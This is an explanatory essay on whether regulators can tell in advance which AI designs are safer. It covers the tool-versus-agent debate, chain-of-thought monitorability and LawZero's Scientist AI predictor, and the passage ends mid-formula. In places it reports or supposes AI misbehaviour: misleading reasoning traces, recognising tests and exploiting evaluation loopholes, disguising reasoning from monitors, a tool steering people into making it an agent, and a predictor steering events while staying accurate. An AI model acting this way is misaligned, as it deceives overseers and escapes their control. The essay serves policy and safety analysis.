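# The regulatory knowledge problem: can regulators tell in advance which AI designs are safer?

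## What a regulator would need to know before favouring a design

Developers of an artificial intelligence system choose its network structure, the goal they train the network towards and the software that surrounds it. Together, these choices make up the system's architecture, or design. Some researchers hold that certain designs are safer than others, and this view can easily lead to calls for governments to require the safer ones or forbid the rest. The regulatory knowledge problem is that a regulator would have to choose such a rule before anyone has the evidence to show that it is right, because the systems that most worry people do not exist yet.

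In 2026, choosing between designs is a practical question. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) cites a warning from safety experts that the novel design of Astra, a model from the US developer OpenAI, could make future AI systems harder to monitor. *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* (2026) proposes that developers design language models for monitoring from the start, by isolating dangerous capabilities and risky strategic reasoning in separate compartments. The paper suggests that this "might" produce a warning signal that is hard to hide, so a regulator who required such a design would be relying on a benefit that the paper presents only as possible.

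Experts dispute three common claims about safer designs. One is that systems that do not act on their own are safer. An AI agent pursues a goal by choosing and taking a series of actions, whereas a tool AI only answers, predicts or advises, and leaves every action to people. A tool AI has fewer ways of doing damage because it cannot act. Experts disagree about whether it would stay a tool, and whether it would be useful enough for anyone to prefer it to an agent.

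Another claim is that designs are safer when people can read their workings, since an overseer who can follow how a system reaches its outputs may catch a fault or a deception before it does harm. But it is unclear how well anyone can read them. Mechanistic interpretability studies a trained network's internals to work out how it computes its outputs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, finds it unclear how much practical value this adds over simpler methods. Many models also write out step-by-step text, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is easier to read but can mislead. Models have presented a logical argument for an answer that they in fact took from a hint, such as the correct option in a multiple-choice test always being "B".

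The claim for verifiable designs is more ambitious: mathematical proof could in principle give AI the kind of numerical assurance that engineers expect of jet engines and nuclear reactors. Formal verification means proving, in a way a machine can check, that a system meets a specification, a precise statement of what it must or must not do. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, current methods cannot give strong assurance about the behaviour of the most advanced systems, although researchers are working on proofs about smaller pieces, such as the code that an AI writes or the measures that contain it. A proof also covers only what the specification covers, and the *Singapore Consensus* warns that small errors in a specification can lead to unacceptable results even when it only has to capture one person's fixed preferences.

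### What developers build, and what they never write

Ordinary software follows instructions that programmers typed. Most current AI rests on neural networks, which learn from examples. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment prepared with guidance from over 100 experts, explains how this works. A network consists of layers of simple connected units, and every connection has a strength, or weight. Developers feed the network a vast number of examples, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. After weeks or months, the network has picked up patterns that nobody coded by hand. Developers decide the structure and the training goal but do not write the behaviour, so an inspector looking for the line of code that makes a model refuse a dangerous request would find only numbers, usually billions of them.

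Developers refine a trained model with further training and combine it with other software into a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that includes several models, a chat interface and web access. Developers also write scaffolding, software that lets a model use tools, keep notes and act in a loop, which can turn a model that answers questions into the core of an agent. The same trained model can therefore serve one customer as a tool and another as an agent. The *Singapore Consensus* reports that agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same model running as a chatbot, so a regulator who inspected only the model would miss this difference in safety.

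Most of the argument about design concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) estimate that frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce and that five to ten US firms produce them. A regulator could monitor so few companies if they disclosed more. But the public and policymakers know little about how developers build and safeguard most advanced models, and they know least about models that companies use only internally.

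### Design rules and outcome rules

A building code can address fire with a design rule, which requires or forbids a way of building something, or an outcome rule, which sets a result to achieve or a test to pass. A design rule might require two layers of plasterboard of a certain thickness around a stairwell. An outcome rule might require that the stairwell wall hold back a fire for an hour in a standard furnace test, and leave the material to the builder. An inspector can check the plasterboard with a tape measure. The furnace test takes more work, but it allows a builder who has found a better material to use it.

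An online forum discussion, *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, shows the same choice in AI. Neuralese, or latent reasoning, is multi-step reasoning that a model does in its internal numbers without writing it out as text. A ban on it would be a design rule. One participant instead suggests a test. A company could deploy a model internally only if testers, doing their best to draw out its abilities, could not get it to carry out sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching it. The monitor could use any interpretability technique the company uses in practice. Anyone who thinks good interpretability tools will make unreadable reasoning safe would have to demonstrate it in the test.

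Legal scholars draw a similar distinction between technology-specific and technology-neutral regulation. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, generally prefer rules about uses and consequences, because firms can avoid a rule about technique by switching techniques. For example, European Union legislation on genetically modified crops targeted recombinant DNA technology, so seed producers turned to mutagenesis, which uses chemicals or radiation to cause random genetic changes. The resulting crops had the traits the producers wanted, fell outside the rule, and may carry comparable or greater risks.

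California's bill SB 1047 would have covered AI models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a rough proxy for the next generation of powerful models. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. That same month, OpenAI released o1, whose gains came from a different kind of training and from more computing time on each question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that the bill would almost certainly not have covered it.

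With an outcome rule, a regulator no longer needs to know that a design is safe, but somebody must have a test that works, and the regulator must know that the test is sound. A wall cannot detect whether it is in a furnace test or a real fire, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI models increasingly can distinguish test settings from real use, and that they also exploit loopholes in evaluations.

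Partly for this reason, Wang and colleagues accept technology-specific rules as a last resort, under three conditions. A neutral rule must be demonstrably impractical, the risk must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology or its configuration, and the rule's benefits must outweigh its harms. Their model case is nuclear safety, since nobody would wait for a meltdown before setting rules for reactors. For an AI design, though, meeting these conditions requires much of the knowledge that is scarce, because a regulator has to know what a particular configuration does to show that a risk comes from it.

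### Dispersed knowledge and late knowledge

Economists met a version of this problem in the debate over central planning. Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that the knowledge a planner would need never exists in one place. Much of it concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a shipper's knowledge of which steamers are sailing half empty, or a dealer's knowledge of a surplus that could cover an interrupted supply. This knowledge cannot reach a central board in usable form, because compiling statistics means lumping together things that differ in location or quality. Hayek concluded that decisions should rest with the "man on the spot", who could learn what he needed to know about the rest of the economy from prices. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economise, even if they never learn the cause.

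The engineers who train an AI model are likely to know which methods failed and which safeguards slow the product down, and they have commercial reasons to keep this knowledge to themselves. A regulator who writes a rule without it may forbid something harmless and overlook a serious risk.

In other respects the argument fits AI badly. Hayek conceded that a body of well-chosen experts may command scientific knowledge best, but added that someone must still choose the experts. Whether agents are more dangerous than tools looks more like a scientific question than a local one, and the experts whom a regulator might choose disagree about it. Hayek's "man on the spot", here the developer, cannot settle it either, because developers poorly understand the inner workings of their own models. Some of the missing knowledge is therefore held by nobody, rather than dispersed among many people. Prices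 do not supply it either, because the harm from an unsafe model can fall on people who never bought it, and the price that the developer receives does not reflect that harm.

Timing is a separate difficulty, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) reconstructs his argument. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know that it has or will have them, and they must still be able to change it. Early on they lack the knowledge, and by the time they have it, they have lost the ability to make changes. Collingridge's example was the motor car. In 1908 it was easy to alter the design and use of cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. By the time those effects were obvious, other technologies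 had developed around the car and would have to change with it. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling) quotes him as saying that by then "control has become costly and slow". The extreme case is lock-in, where switching to another design costs too much even if that design is better.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can entrench ineffective measures and waiting can leave society exposed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) leans towards acting early. It argues from the history of internet governance that early design choices shape later oversight problems, and that the chance to set up effective rules may not last.

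Cars are an imperfect guide to AI. Developers replace frontier models quickly, and practically every other frontier company copied o1's approach after it appeared, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan. The design of leading systems can evidently still change fast when the change makes them more capable. It is much less clear that firms would move as fast towards a safer design that made their systems less capable. Some decisions are also immediately irreversible, because nobody can recall a model once its developer has released the weights for download.

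Croy also objects that ignorance is rarely total. The electric car was new in 1990, but people could forecast its consequences far better than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of the car. A regulator in 2026 is in a similar middle position, with several years' experience of large language models but none of whatever replaces them.

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge thought the dilemma could be overcome. He advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes they can find quickly and undo cheaply, and to keep several technical options open. Croy replies that this flexibility costs money and that nobody can estimate how much at the outset. In 1908, for example, no one could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution. Croy therefore recommends only that some of the options under development always be easy to correct.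 Applied to AI, even this weaker advice counts against a rule that imposes one design on everybody. It favours measures that keep a possibly safer design in use while evidence comes in. How strong that evidence must be before a government goes further depends on costs and odds as well as on knowledge.

### Four questions to ask of any design

Calling a design safer involves several claims, and a regulator may be able to establish only some of them.

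A regulator would need to know whether people outside the company can define the property and check it. At least one property, opaque serial depth, has a precise definition. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2026) defines it as the longest run of sequential computation that a system can do without passing through readable text, and gives an algorithm for calculating an upper limit for a given network. Outsiders still need details of the network to run the algorithm. Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* accompanies a proposal that companies share information on how far their architectures allow latent reasoning.

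Other quantities are harder to define than they look. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a law that counts training computation includes the computation that produced artificial training data, or a run that failed and restarted. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *Toward a Federal Framework*, compared frontier AI rules up to June 2026 and found that governments still disagree on key definitions. Outsiders can also check different things at different companies. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Anthropic can return a model's raw chain of thought to customers, while OpenAI's reasoning models give only summaries. Google shows the full text in its own console, but its programming interface supplies only a cryptographic signature.

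A regulator would need to know whether a design's safety property lasts as developers scale the system up, retrain it and build it into larger ones. Other firms can modify a model without knowing how its developer made it. The *Singapore Consensus* notes that methods meant to permanently remove dangerous knowledge from downloadable models have withstood only several hundred steps of hostile retraining. Readable reasoning is also fragile, because a model trained to produce acceptable reasoning may learn to disguise its actual reasoning.

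Even a property that lasts may not make a system safer, so a regulator also has to ask whether it reduces harm. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of the legal scholar Matthijs Maas's book on AI governance, reports that he is sceptical of bans on AI techniques because techniques either have both good and bad uses or do not correspond clearly to identifiable harms. Maas would target capabilities instead. Autonomy illustrates the difficulty of linking a property to harm, because a rule against autonomy alone would cover a robotic lawn mower, which is highly autonomous but easy to control. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is just as easy to control, though it is highly capable in one narrow field. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, the systems hardest to control combine autonomy with broad scope and high competence. A regulator should also compare a forbidden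 design with whatever firms would build in its place, as the seed producers showed.

Finally, a regulator would need to know what the property costs and whether firms would keep it without a rule. If a safer design is also cheaper or sells better, a rule adds little and may lock firms into that design. If it is more expensive, a firm that drops it gains an advantage over its rivals. A rule could then make a difference, but the regulator has to estimate what the rule would cost. Companies will not necessarily use a safer method just because it exists. The *Singapore Consensus* observes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and calls for stronger incentives to adopt them. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes a modest incentive to keep reasoning readable. Developers would regularly publish a few specific indicators, which would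 give them more reason to preserve the property and let independent evaluators see whether they were giving it up.

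## Tool AI: the 2012 forecast that advanced AI would stay non-agentic

Since at least 2012, people have argued about whether advanced AI would advise humans or act on its own. Enough time has passed to compare their arguments with what developers built.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, had spent some time assessing the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that studied the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI). By AGI, the institute meant a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. It assumed that an AGI would try to maximise some measure, called a utility function, and wanted to work out which measure would be safe. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) objected that the institute had neglected the possibility that an AGI would not try to maximise anything.

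Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. The program isn't designed to bring about any outcome, so tricking the driver would serve no purpose. In Karnofsky's account, tools and agents both first calculate which action would score best on some measure, given the data they have. A tool then displays the calculation, including the likely consequences and the alternatives, while an agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate calculation from execution, they can write the display and leave out the execution.

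Karnofsky thought that tool AI "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work", since practically all existing software could run as a tool. He accepted that some programmers might still release an agent in a race for power, and wanted security measures to stop them. He was not highly confident that intelligence always comes in separable steps. Other people had objected that a tool would have to act to collect data. Karnofsky replied that it could explain what data it needed and let people decide. He added that people could gradually drop particular reviews once experience showed that the process worked, which is roughly how a tool becomes an agent.

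### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied for the institute in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), arguing that a tool sounds simple only because it is described in English. A general planner would have to understand what the user wants, predict the consequences of actions, find good plans without checking every possible one, and explain them. Karnofsky had not said how any of these parts would work. Even explaining a plan is hard. If someone asks a chess computer why it moved a pawn, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible move sequences. If a tool proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people might be unable to check that the protein would fold as predicted.

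One obvious remedy, having the tool prefer plans that people understand and predictions that come true, could go wrong, as Yudkowsky showed with an example borrowed from a commenter. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool replies that death is certain and near, the patient commits suicide in despair, and the disease is gone at no cost. A program that only displays text can still do harm if it selects the text for its effect on the reader.

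Yudkowsky also disputed that tools were the natural form of software. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without the user's permission. Factory robots move without first suggesting the movement to a worker, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the software that involves them in decisions and overlook the rest. He added that tool AI had not been the obvious solution to AI pioneers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, so its absence from the institute's writings did not show negligence.

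Finally, Yudkowsky thought that comparing the safety of designs took specialised skills, and that a specialist would have to understand exactly what routing a plan through a human being achieves. He had tried to describe this precisely and admitted that he had not made much progress. So if a regulator had required human approval in 2012, nobody in the debate could yet have measured the benefit.

### Why tools might turn into agents

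Yudkowsky had said that software usually acts alone because human advice costs too much or adds too little. Gwern Branwen developed this into an economic argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* and added a technical one.

The economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how the slowest step limits a process. Suppose a program takes ten minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes ten minutes to approve it. However fast the program becomes, the whole process can become at most twice as fast. In general, if the person accounts for a fraction *h* of the total time, speeding up everything else can multiply the pace by at most 1/*h*. Removing the person also brings a larger speedup as the program improves. It doubles the pace when the program needs ten minutes and multiplies it by eleven when the program needs one.

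Gwern's examples include chess played by teams of humans and computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the program did most of the playing, and the human helped by choosing among its suggestions. From around 2007, human mistakes, including mouse slips, increasingly decided games. Another example is the US Air Force's struggle to hire and keep enough people to oversee its drones. Gwern accepted that laws and the fear of rare disasters could slow the move to agents, but expected the pressure to adopt them to remain. A rule requiring tool AI would therefore have to restrain firms that always had a reason to evade it.

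The technical argument is that a system becomes more capable, even at answering questions, when it can choose its own data, computations and experiments. Suppose a system must find the point between 0 and 1 where the correct label changes from "no" to "yes". If it receives labelled points at random, it needs roughly 1/ε of them to locate the change to within ε, or about a thousand for an accuracy of 0.001. If it can choose which points to have labelled, it can start in the middle and halve the remaining interval each time, which takes about log₂(1/ε) labels, or ten for the same accuracy. Gwern cites a theoretical reduction of this form for a toy problem, and argues that real systems benefit similarly when they choose which examples to train on, how long to work on a hard question or even how to design a network.

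AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, shows the benefit of experimenting. It first learned to predict moves from records of human games, which brought it to a professional level. It then surpassed every human player by playing against itself and exploring positions absent from those records. Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool, since an agent can always act as a tool by declining to act. This assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting does not help.

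The weakness of the technical argument is that it counts very different things as actions. Gwern includes attention, the mechanism by which a network gives more weight to some parts of its input. Weighting the words in a sentence is no threat to anyone, and a regulator would care much more about a network that can send emails. The technical argument gives developers good reason to let systems make choices during training, but less reason to let the finished product act in the world. The economic argument is a stronger case for letting products act. Gwern also concedes that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, is "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch".

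In both of these arguments, people choose agents because agents work better. Stuart Armstrong, in *Tools want to become agents*, suggested that a tool's own advice could also lead people to create an agent. If someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available, those resources include the tool itself, which may be the most capable thing its owner has. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, and the more capable the tool is, the better this plan becomes. The plan need not state this openly. It could be a complicated scheme that converts the tool as a side effect, or one that leaves people consulting the tool so often that they end up carrying out its decisions.

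Commenters objected that a tool instructed to do something finite and then stop would have no reason to create an agent that carries on. The reply was that "suggest a plan and stop" limits the tool but not the contents of the plan. The discussion left open how far this argument extends from a toy example to real systems. Another commenter asked how to keep people from gradually making a tool more of an agent when each small step seems like a good idea at the time. So far, developers have made their tools more agentic without the tools persuading them to.

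### The case that tools would be enough

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that people had wrongly modelled advanced AI on a single mind with goals, while the AI industry produces services. An AI service, as defined on the forum LessWrong, delivers bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler's example is a translation system, which could become better than any human translator and draw on vast knowledge of the world, and still do nothing but translate.

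Enough services of this kind, including services that develop new services, would together amount to general intelligence. Agents would be one product among many, and Drexler thought all-purpose ones offered "no compelling value". He also thought people could guide and monitor AI research without approving each step, so human review need not slow it down, and he saw little competitive pressure to hand strategic decisions to machines. He did not think this made the world safe, because the same services could help someone build a dangerous agent.

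The computer scientist Boaz Barak made a different case after large language models had arrived. In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (Windows on Theory, 2023), he compared such a model to a forklift. Barak is much weaker than the strength athlete Olga Liashchuk, but with a forklift he is stronger than she is. Strength can belong to a combination of person and machine, and Barak thinks that intelligence can too. Developers used the vast majority of a GPT model's computation to train it on a single task, predicting how a sequence continues, with data that already existed. Barak argued that the result is a general problem-solver with no goals of its own.

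This is a serious reply to Gwern's technical argument because it locates most of the capability in a part of the system that never acted. Barak's view still allows for agents, since the forklift can serve an AI agent as easily as a person, and developers can turn the model into such an agent through further training or a suitable prompt. He expected this to make a world of many competing agents more likely than one dominated by a single agent, but did not claim that such a world would be safer. If he is right about where the capability comes from, most of the resources needed to build an agent go into building a tool, and turning that tool into an agent takes little more.

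### How text predictors became agents

OpenAI released GPT-3, a large text predictor, in 2020. Like the tool Karnofsky had described, it was general-purpose and took no actions. But it did not list possible actions with a score for each, and it had no separate calculating step to display to the user. Its programmers had trained it to continue text, and much of the training text was by or about people pursuing goals.

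A text predictor can produce an agent's behaviour without being an agent. The AI company Conjecture published an analogy with physics, in which the laws of physics have no goals but a simulation that runs on them can contain creatures that do, as well as rocks. Similarly, a language model can continue a schemer's words or a weather report, depending on how the text begins. Gwern had earlier worried that a tool's internal planning might produce dangerous behaviour, but writes that this seemed mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3 could imitate agents.

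Developers used ordinary software to turn the imitation into action. A developer writes a prompt that states a goal and lists some commands, such as searching the web or running a program. The model continues the text with one of the commands. A short script runs the command and adds the result to the text, and the cycle repeats until the model writes that it has finished. Slides by the researcher Shunyu Yao, in *Language Agents*, show why this approach spread. Rule-based agents could require experts to write millions of lines of rules, and agents that learned by trial and error could need millions of rounds of training. Neither kind coped well with new tasks, but a language model could reason in words about an unfamiliar task and then act on its reasoning.

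Developers then trained models to work in the loop. The programmer Simon Willison quotes an OpenAI insider who describes Codex, the company's software engineering agent, as a model plus a "harness" of instructions and tools. OpenAI trains the Codex models "in the presence of the harness", so they learn to use tools and to work in a loop. Because this training shapes the model to act, the agent is no longer a neutral predictor with a script attached.

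AI systems can now complete much longer tasks than they could in 2019. The evaluation organisation METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert would need to do it, and a model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds on software tasks. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a post from early 2026 by a METR researcher, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached about five hours, and horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. The researcher had forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026 but soon judged that too cautious. As of December 2026, leading agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

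These figures are less exact than they look. METR's January update (METR, 2026) used 228 tasks. Only 31 were eight hours or longer, and METR had timed humans on just five of those. The upper end of its range for Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times its central estimate. The tasks also come from software engineering, where a program can often check whether the work succeeded. But an error of that size would not change the verdict on the 2012 forecast, because an AI system with a horizon of even a few hours is choosing and taking long series of actions.

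Karnofsky was right that a very capable general system could exist as a tool, but wrong that this would remain the default. Gwern's economic argument has held up best. Drexler was right that companies would sell AI as services for particular tasks, but one general model now supplies many of those services and can also run as an agent. Barak's account fits the models of 2023 well but later ones less well, because reinforcement learning has produced large gains of its own since OpenAI's o1 in 2024. Nobody has tested Karnofsky's central claim, that a world with only tools would be safer, because no such world came about.

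### A rule written in 2020

Suppose a government had accepted the argument for tool AI in the summer of 2020 and required every advanced AI model to be non-agentic. The drafters would have needed to define "non-agentic". The commenters under Armstrong's post could not agree on a definition, and argued over robot vacuum cleaners, thermostats and driverless cars. A reasonable definition might have said that a model may only output information, and that developers may not train it by rewarding it for the results of its actions.

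GPT-3, translation systems, image classifiers and programs that predict the shapes of proteins would easily have passed a test for non-agentic AI. AlphaGo would have failed, although it only plays a board game. YouTube's recommendation system would probably have failed too, because Google had moved it from predicting the next video to a form of reinforcement learning.

The day after GPT-3 passed, any customer could have written the script described above and given it a goal. An inspector would have found the model's weights unchanged, since the script affects only the model's input and what happens to its output. This might not have worried anyone, because GPT-3 would have made a poor agent and soon lost track of its task. But developers could have gone on training larger predictors under the same rule. Each would have passed for the same reason as GPT-3 and worked better in the same script,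 so the danger the rule was meant to prevent would have grown without anybody breaking it.

The drafters could have tried to close the gap by banning reinforcement learning. That would have stopped OpenAI from training Codex models as it does now, and might have kept agents unreliable for longer. But it would also have banned the method developers used to make chatbots, which were tools, follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Developers could also have gotten around the ban by training agents in other ways. Gwern points to Decision Transformer, which learns to act by predicting recorded sequences of actions and rewards, much as a language model predicts text.

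Alternatively, the rule could have forbidden anyone to connect a model to software that carries out its outputs. That would have covered the script, but also an email filter that moves spam to another folder. A government would have had to enforce the rule against every business that uses a model, whereas the original rule applied to a few developers. If people could download the model, the government could not have known who was using it. The rule would also have prevented the work that agents now do, and nobody in 2020 could have estimated the value of that work.

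### What a regulator could have known in 2012, 2020 and 2024

In 2012, a regulator could have learned that tool AI was unlikely to stay non-agentic. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a forum post that reprinted his argument for discussion, drew replies that briefly made this point. One commenter wrote that the technology for a tool AGI would also be the technology for an agent, and that demand for agents would be no lower than it already was. But the regulator would have had little reason to believe an anonymous commenter over Karnofsky, whose friends in technical fields often found the idea of tool AI intuitive.

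Asking experts would not have settled whether advanced AI would stay non-agentic. Karnofsky announced in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) that he had revised his views, and he gave his reasons in a longer Open Philanthropy document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He had taken AI researchers' silence as a sign that they had strong arguments against the institute, probably related to tools and agents. After meeting more people who worked in AI, he got the sense that their colleagues were largely uninterested in the institute's topics, or avoided them for fear of seeming unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons to dismiss the risks. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise. He also came to think that reinforcement learning might make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool, and that modern methods made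 systems much harder to understand than he had assumed. He still thought the tool approach had some potential.

By 2020, a regulator who had read Gwern's essay and watched GPT-3 imitate characters with goals could have seen that a rule about models would miss agents built around them. The regulator could not have known whether such agents would ever work, because nobody had a model good enough to try. There was also little evidence to support a forecast that agents would complete day-long software tasks within six years.

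In 2024, the evidence was much better. Developers had been running language models in loops for more than a year, and in September o1 showed how much reinforcement learning could add. The best models still had time horizons of less than an hour, and researchers did not publish the doubling trend until the following year. A regulator could have known that the same model can be a tool or an agent depending on the software around it, and that companies were working hard to build agents. But it could not have said how much safety a person's approval adds, which Yudkowsky had been unable to state precisely twelve years earlier. Nor could it have known whether someone might build a predictor that is hard to turn into an agent, as the non-profit LawZero now hopes to do with its Scientist AI.

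## Scientist AI: a predictor designed to have no goals

In 2012, Yudkowsky objected that Karnofsky had not said how any part of a general tool AI would work. LawZero, a Montreal non-profit whose scientific director is the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, has since described one in detail. Its Scientist AI would estimate how likely a statement is to be true. LawZero wants to train it so that it has no reason to prefer one outcome in the world to another.

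The basic design appeared in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and twelve co-authors. They argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and the ability to act on the world. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be very intelligent but cannot act on the world. Scientist AI would be intelligent, but it would have no goals and could only state probabilities. Removing either goals or the ability to act should be enough, but Bengio and his co-authors restrict both because agency comes in degrees and one safeguard might fail.

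The design consists of a world model and an inference machine. The world model generates theories of cause and effect that could explain the data, and gives more weight to those that are short and fit the data well. The inference machine uses the weighted theories to answer questions. These are different tasks because a short theory can still be hard to use. For example, the rules of the board game Go fit on a page of code, but playing it well takes a large neural network.

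The inference machine takes a question and a possible answer, and returns the probability that the answer is right, averaged over the theories. Suppose two theories fit the data on a new drug equally well, but only one implies that the drug will damage the liver. An ordinary network might learn either theory and give a confident answer based on it. The inference machine should return a probability of damage of about one half, which is high enough to stop a trial.

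By 2025, researchers had tried the necessary training methods only on theories that were about particular fields and short enough for a fairly small network to write out. LawZero therefore planned to start by adapting an existing language model into a guardrail, which blocks risky actions by other AI systems, and to train a full Scientist AI from scratch later.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) focus on the Predictor, the component that answers questions. They try to show that training is unlikely to give it dangerous hidden goals.

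### "Someone claimed X" and "X is true"

Text predictors such as GPT-3 can imitate the people who wrote their training text, including their aims and mistakes. Bengio and colleagues would therefore convert the training data before training the Predictor on it. Software would mark each record as either a factual observation or a communication act. Factual observations are direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements. A communication act records that somebody said something, along with the source and date.

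Most text would be recorded as communication acts. For example, the Flat Earth Society claims on its website that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The converted text would be a record that the society made this claim in 2025, which is true even though the claim is false. Even "Hello!", which is neither true nor false, can become a true record of who said it.

The Predictor then has to work out which claims are true. Whenever a record shows that someone claimed X, the training procedure must include "X is true" among the possible explanations, and the Predictor estimates its probability from the rest of the data. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), LawZero's non-technical overview, gives the example of an internet flooded with pages saying that the Earth is flat. An ordinary model trained on those pages would start to repeat the claim, while Scientist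 AI would mainly learn more about the people making the claim.

This approach relies on the truth usually being the simplest explanation of what people say. If a compound is poisonous, that one fact can explain laboratory notes, warning labels in several languages and hospital records. The approach should work less well where there are few measurements and many people repeat the same error. Bengio and colleagues say that whether it works outside science and mathematics needs to be tested. They specify what the conversion software must achieve but do not provide a finished algorithm for it.

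### A forecast that changes the event

A forecaster can be accurate and still pursue a goal if its forecasts affect events. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup, predicts that Brazil will lose, and then throws the game.

LawZero's answer is consequence invariance, which means that no part of the training process may reward, rank or select a Predictor because of what its answers cause in the world. Developers may score it only on how well it explains a fixed set of data, given fixed starting assumptions. This rules out rewarding answers that users like and, less obviously, releasing several versions and keeping the one whose forecasts came true. Developers may record what happened after a release, but only as data for a later training run.

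A toy example from Bengio and colleagues shows that a Predictor can be perfectly accurate and still steer events toward a goal. A number starts at 0 and moves up or down by one at each step. The Predictor publishes a forecast of the chance that the next move is up, and the forecast influences the move. Any forecast between 25% and 75% is perfectly accurate, because the chance of moving up becomes whatever was forecast. A Predictor with the goal of bringing the number to 10 could forecast 75% whenever the number was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above, and nobody could detect this by checking its accuracy.

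The formal definition of consequence invariance considers what happens when someone relabels the future in a way that the starting assumptions cannot distinguish, in this case by swapping up and down. The Predictor must give matching answers in the mirrored world. If *z* is the current number, its forecasts must therefore satisfy

Q(up | *z*) + Q(up | −*z*) = 1

where Q(up | *z*) is the probability that the Predictor gives to an upward move from *z*. The Predictor that steers towards 10 says 75% both at 3 and at −3. These add up to 1.5, so it fails. A Predictor that always says 50% passes. Unfortunately, so does one that steers towards 0, since it says 25% at 3 and 75% at −3. The authors acknowledge this gap. They add that the protection depends on how many such symmetries a situation has, which they do not analyse.

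They prove that an ideal Predictor, which draws exactly the right conclusions from its data and starting assumptions, is consequence-invariant. A partly trained Predictor will almost certainly make lopsided errors, so they require consequence-invariance only of the training process.

The system still has to choose a forecast to publish. According to Fornasiere and colleagues, LawZero would ask the Predictor only conditional questions during training, such as how likely an event would be if the system published a forecast of 30%. When the system is in use, its scaffolding looks for a forecast *q* that remains correct after publication:

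*q* = Q(event | the system publishes *q*)

In the toy example, many values of *q* satisfy this equation. The scaffolding chooses among them by written rules, such as preferring the forecast with the least predicted harm. If no value satisfies the equation, it can take the one that comes closest. The choice still affects the world, but auditors can read the rules used to make it.

### The guardrail

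Before the system releases an answer, the scaffolding uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the system releases the answer and if it gives none. The scaffolding converts each probability *p* to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where an increase of about 0.69 doubles the odds. If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of harm by a set amount or more, the system gives no answer.

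LawZero illustrates this with a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would. It then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the system withholds it.

The guardrail takes consequences into account, although the Predictor's training may not. The paper treats this as acceptable because people write the guardrail's rule and can read it. But the guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates of harm, and a Predictor with a hidden goal could give low estimates for exactly the answers that served it. The paper's main theorem concerns how likely training is to produce such a Predictor.

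### The safety bound

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with a system that never answers. Training involves chance, because developers start from random weights and feed in the data in random order. At every step of training, the theorem states that

Pr(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

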